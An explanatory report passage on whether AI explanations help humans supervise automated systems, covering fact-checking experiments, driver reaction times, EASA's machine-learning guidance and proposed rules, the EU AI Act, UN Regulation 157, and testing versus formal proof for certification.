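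Studies of people who check AI answers suggest that the form of an explanation can matter as much as its accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people fact-checking sentences written by an AI model. A second AI system searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate.

The system was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was correct on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The team therefore gave these sentences to people and tried ten forms of AI assistance.

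Search results and quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people judged the 280 sentences with only the search results and quotations and the AI judged the rest.

The experiment found no measurable harm, but it could have missed a small effect because the AI was wrong about only some 110 of the 280 sentences. As raters gained experience, evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms that pushed people towards an answer made them less accurate.

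In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. When the AI had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching errors. On 122 test questions, these gains amount to about eight more correct answers when the AI was right and four when it was wrong. The figures fit the overall gain if "right" means that the AI's first answer was correct. Its second answer may then have been correct on some of the questions counted as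 wrong.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they may seem, since neither form of assistance measurably hurt people when the AI was wrong. Jain's gives better evidence about what to leave out of the assistance, because the team compared evidence alone with versions that included a verdict. Consistent with Jain's result, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that helping people test hypotheses left their evidence threshold close to what it was without AI, whereas recommendations could shift it even when overall performance looked similar.

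A car might show its supervisor evidence, such as a display of detected objects, or a verdict, such as a green light or the words "road clear". The supervisor can compare the objects with the street, but can only accept or reject the verdict.

### A driver with two seconds

That comparison takes time. Jain's raters spent about two minutes and 20 seconds on each sentence and could search the web before answering. Suppose instead that a car travelling at 30 mph is two seconds, or 27 metres, from a pedestrian. The car needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. That leaves the driver only about one second to notice the danger, decide and press the brake, and looking at a display of evidence could use up that second.

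The tasks also differ in ways that extra time would not fix. A fact-checker knows which sentence to judge, whereas a driver has to notice that something needs judging. Jain's raters had good reason to stay alert because the AI was wrong about four in ten of the sentences they were given, but a supervisor may go months without seeing a dangerous failure. Rejecting a correct fact does little harm, while braking for nothing can cause a collision.

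One of Wang's scenarios left time for an explanation before the emergency, because the parked vehicle that hid a pedestrian was visible from about 70 metres. At 30 mph, the driver has about five seconds to look at the vehicle and move a foot to the brake. A display of detected objects could direct the driver's attention to the vehicle, but it could also draw their eyes to the boxes on the display and away from the gap where the pedestrian will appear.

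A proper test of whether explanations help drivers supervise would require long, mostly uneventful drives with many normal hazards and a rare failure. Each driver could be surprised only once, because people watch more closely after a near miss. If a display raised the share of drivers who caught the failure from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 drivers with the display and 200 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. They would also have to test drivers again after weeks of use, since Jain's results show that help that works at first can stop working with practice.

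## Aviation rules: what explanations EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The paper lists what EASA expects from applicants, the companies that want approval for an AI system, and tries to specify what pilots should learn from such systems.

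The concept paper is guidance and is not binding by itself, but it has some practical force because EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. The first systems are likely to be modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts as a probable first application, followed by traffic detection.

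### Explanations for engineers and for the crew

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. It distinguishes two kinds by who needs the information. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. "Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

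| | Engineers, certifiers and investigators | Crew, controllers and other users |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How inputs lead to outputs; remaining bias; any unintended behaviour | Whatever lets the user judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| Level of detail | Very high | Depends on expertise, time pressure and trust in the system |
| Timing | During development and after operation | Before, during or after the action, and on request |
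| Recording | Inputs, outputs and results of the system's self-monitoring | Interactions between the user and the system |

For the first group, an explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. EASA mentions heat maps only as an example of how to explain single outputs of an image network. It does not require a model that people can read, so an applicant could meet these objectives with post-hoc explanations alone.

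EASA suggests that an explanation for the crew might include the goal of an action, the factors the system considered, the trade-offs it made and the source of its data. For instance, two pilots may have weather information from different sources, and each needs to know which source the other is relying on.

EASA also requires the explanation to be valid (EXP-17), but it states this objective in one sentence and suggests no way of meeting it. It gives about a page of advice on how much detail to provide, so applicants get much more help in making an explanation clear than in showing that it is faithful. Its treatment of validity is the weakest part of the guidance, because a heat map or a written reason can easily mislead.

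EASA's advice on detail could also let rare mistakes go unnoticed. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system might accept a shorter explanation. That suits routine work, but the drone experiments suggest that people may check a highly reliable system's explanations least carefully, and a shorter explanation could leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake. Users should be able to ask for more detail, but those who trust the system have little reason to.

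Recording is the most concrete requirement. It should start automatically by the time the AI system begins operating and continue until the system stops. The recordings should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find any breakdown in communication between the crew and the system, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain an accident. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in memory that can survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. The applicant must also supply the tools that convert the data into a form people can read.

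EASA wants records from ordinary flights as well. With these, an airline can check how its crews use the system, and the manufacturer can look for drift, a gradual change in the system's operating conditions. For example, a system trained mostly on clear-weather approaches might perform worse after a move to an airport with frequent fog, without any single alarming event.

### More authority, up to a point

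How much explanation the crew should get depends on how much authority the system has.

| AI level | Example from EASA | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: improves the user's information | Better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B: helps the user decide | Assistant that proposes an airport to divert to | Enough to support the user's decision |
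| 2A: acts to help the user, under oversight | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Feedback on the system's decisions and actions |
| 2B: works with the user towards a shared goal | Virtual co-pilot | Reasons that the two can discuss and revise |
| 3A: acts by itself, but the user can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to override it when needed |
| 3B: acts with no user involved | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

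At Level 2B, EASA expects the system to detect when a crew is following a poor plan, propose another and explain why. The crew must be able to reject the proposal. This exchange is close to a conversation between two pilots, and involves much more than the one-line reasons given to passengers in a self-driving car.

The most powerful systems, in the last row, do not have to explain anything to the crew. Explainability requirements for engineers and investigators still apply at every level, and become stricter as the consequences of a failure become more serious. A fully autonomous aircraft would need good records because no pilot could describe what happened.

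EASA also limits where applicants can use AI. Aviation software and hardware have grades, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to lower grades for less critical functions. For models trained on labelled data, EASA said it would initially accept no AI components containing grade A or B items. For models trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only grade D.

### An assistant that lowers the undercarriage

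One of EASA's examples is an AI system that can lower the landing gear. The system would have to tell the crew first, whether or not they must acknowledge the message, because lowering the gear affects the aircraft's performance.

Suppose such an assistant finds the runway with a camera, as does a visual landing guidance system in another of EASA's use cases. It estimates the distance to the runway and lowers the undercarriage 5 miles out. Because it acts under the crew's oversight, it would be a Level 2A system. EASA's requirements could then lead to the following explanations, with invented details:

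| Stage | For the crew | For engineers and investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Runway found by camera, 5 miles ahead", or a warning that confidence is low | Camera images, confidence, and a heat map of what the network responded to |
| Decision | "Lowering undercarriage in 10 seconds for landing" | The inputs to the decision, the rule or model that made it, and its output |
| Action | Whether the undercarriage is down and locked | The time of the command and the response of the undercarriage |

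The message about the decision gives the crew time to object. The perception message may be more useful, because it includes the source of the distance. If the network has mistaken another strip of concrete for the runway and the aircraft is 9 miles away, the crew can compare the camera's figure with the navigation display. Without the source, they would have a faithful account of the decision but no sign that its input was wrong. The action needs little explanation, since an ordinary cockpit indicator shows whether the wheels are down.

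A failure by the camera to find the runway would be harder to notice, because the assistant would do nothing and a system that explains only its actions would have nothing to explain. A "runway not found" message could be more useful to the crew than any explanation of a successful landing. EASA deals with this through monitoring. The system should check whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for and whether its confidence is high enough, and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

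The recording requirements also leave the applicant to decide what counts as the AI system. They cover the system's inputs and outputs, but do not explicitly mention values passed from one stage to the next. If the applicant treats the whole assistant as one system, the estimated distance is internal, and the recorder might store only the images and the command. The Tempe crash was easy to reconstruct because the values at each stage had been recorded. EASA does say that the record must reveal unexpected behaviour, so investigators could argue that it should include the distance.

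EASA sees no benefit in giving the crew a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. It relies instead on training, which it calls "latent explainability". Pilots who have learned how the assistant works can often interpret its behaviour without a message. This is sensible when the system behaves as it did in training, but what pilots learned may mislead them when it fails in a new way.

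### From guidance to proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a proposal to turn its general approach into detailed specifications. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the NPA is the first of two proposals, and the second would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

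The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn while operating. The required level of assurance would depend on the severity and likelihood of harm. Operational explainability would become part of a specification on human-centred design, linked to Article 13 of the AI Act.

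EASA also rearranged parts of its ethics guidance, moving a provision on interaction with AI to explainability and one on over-reliance to human factors, according to slides by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. On these accounts, the proposal changes the legal status of explanations more than their content. It would turn an objective in a concept paper into part of a formal specification.

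The ban on learning during operation also helps investigators. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that models should learn offline and that each update should go through a controlled, documented change process. If the manufacturer keeps every approved version, investigators can rerun the model that was flying at the time of the accident. If the system changed itself during each flight, they would need a copy from just before the accident.

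EASA had not issued a final decision by September 2026. The comment period was originally due to end on 10 February, according to 120magl. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that it closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. The second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still to come. It could affect many activities, since EASA lists rules on pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes among those related to the work.

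In June, EASA (2026) opened a proposed new edition of the concept paper, Issue 03, for comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, reports that the proposal keeps the split between operational and development explainability.

For Level 3, the same post describes two proposed forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, so this offers little protection against silent failures like the ones in the driving simulator. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the first one, but this offers little protection against faulty inputs that both systems share.

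### The AI Act and the UN's driving rules

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and oversight measures and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not clearly require a reason for every output.

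Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An explanation may help, but a provider could also try to comply through good training, clear warnings and a stop button. Article 12 separately covers the duty to keep automatic logs.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act. According to IntuitionLabs, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. Aircraft are in a part of Annex I to which Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take those articles into account when it makes aviation rules, so an aircraft manufacturer would meet them through EASA's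 specifications. The same applies to cars through vehicle legislation.

The UN's rules for automated driving require less explanation than EASA's. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without constant supervision, mainly on motorways. The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and authorities check this through documents and tests. The car must show the driver whether the system is active and signal when to take over. It must also record events such as activation, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions.

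Some records include a coded reason, such as whether a request to take over followed a planned event or a system failure. But the regulation does not require a list of the objects the car detected or the paths it predicted. After a crash like the one in Tempe, the required record might show that no emergency manoeuvre had started, but not that the software had kept changing how it classified the woman. A broader, more recently drafted UN regulation for automated driving centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. It also relies on audits, tests and monitoring in service.

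| Rules | Explanation | Record | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper (guidance) | Yes, for engineers at every level and for users where their role requires it | Yes | Yes |
| NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Yes, for users | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information to interpret and oversee the system; not clearly a reason for each output | In Article 12 | In other articles |
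| UN Regulation No. 157 | No, only the system's status and requests to take over | Yes, of specified events | Yes |

### Testing, proof and explanation as evidence

A certifier mainly needs to know how often a system fails and under what conditions, and explanations don't provide this information. Aviation achieved its safety record with conventional software that didn't explain its outputs. Its software standard, DO-178, instead requires developers to trace each requirement through the code and its tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points to this tradition as proof that regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for complex systems, and argues that AI regulation lacks such thresholds.

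Neural networks are hard to fit into that tradition because no line of code corresponds to "recognise the runway". Certifiers have to rely more on testing, and the amount they need depends on how rare failures must be. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures, a company would need 3 billion hours of faultless operation, which would take one aircraft flying day and night more than 340,000 years.

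But EASA does not propose to accept AI in such functions yet. If a less serious failure is allowed once in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without one would be enough, and 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in one year. The objection that testing is enough is therefore strongest for the less critical systems that are likely to come first. Even for these systems, the hours count only if they represent the conditions in which the system will fly, and a substantial update may mean starting the count again.

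EASA asks applicants to show that their tests cover the full range of conditions in which their system is meant to operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide that range into small cells and check the data and the model's stability in each. If there are ten conditions, such as visibility and the angle of the sun, and each is split into ten ranges, there are 10 billion cells. Some combinations never occur, but far too many remain to test one by one.

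Proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how Reluplex, the checking tool from the decision-tree experiments, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks receive a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down exactly what should happen for each range of values. For the landing camera, they would first need a formula covering every image containing a runway. A proof about the undercarriage controller would be more practical, but it would assume that the distance was correct, as the proofs about decision trees did.

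EASA asks for explanations in addition to testing and development checks. It calls confidence in a system's performance a prerequisite, without which explainability is "impractical". It asks for both because these checks may still leave engineers with too little insight into a complex network. Explanations should help them find bias and unintended behaviour. EASA (2026) adds that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements, and tests based on those requirements can miss whatever the requirements leave out.

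Suppose the landing camera passes every test, but a heat map highlights the approach lights instead of the runway. Engineers now have a reason to run a test they might not otherwise have thought of, with the lights switched off. If the network fails, that test result is the evidence a certifier should use.

EASA told Halldale that explanations in the cockpit help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Even a very reliable system will sometimes be wrong, and testing before release cannot establish whether the distance displayed on a particular approach is correct. Experiments with pilots are needed to find out whether explanations help them notice such errors, since the results from drivers and drone operators are mixed.

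The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this would rule out the landing camera's neural network. EASA accepts that people may not always be able to open the black box and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. It could approve the camera for a function of limited criticality if the applicant had good test results and the crew could check the distance against another instrument.
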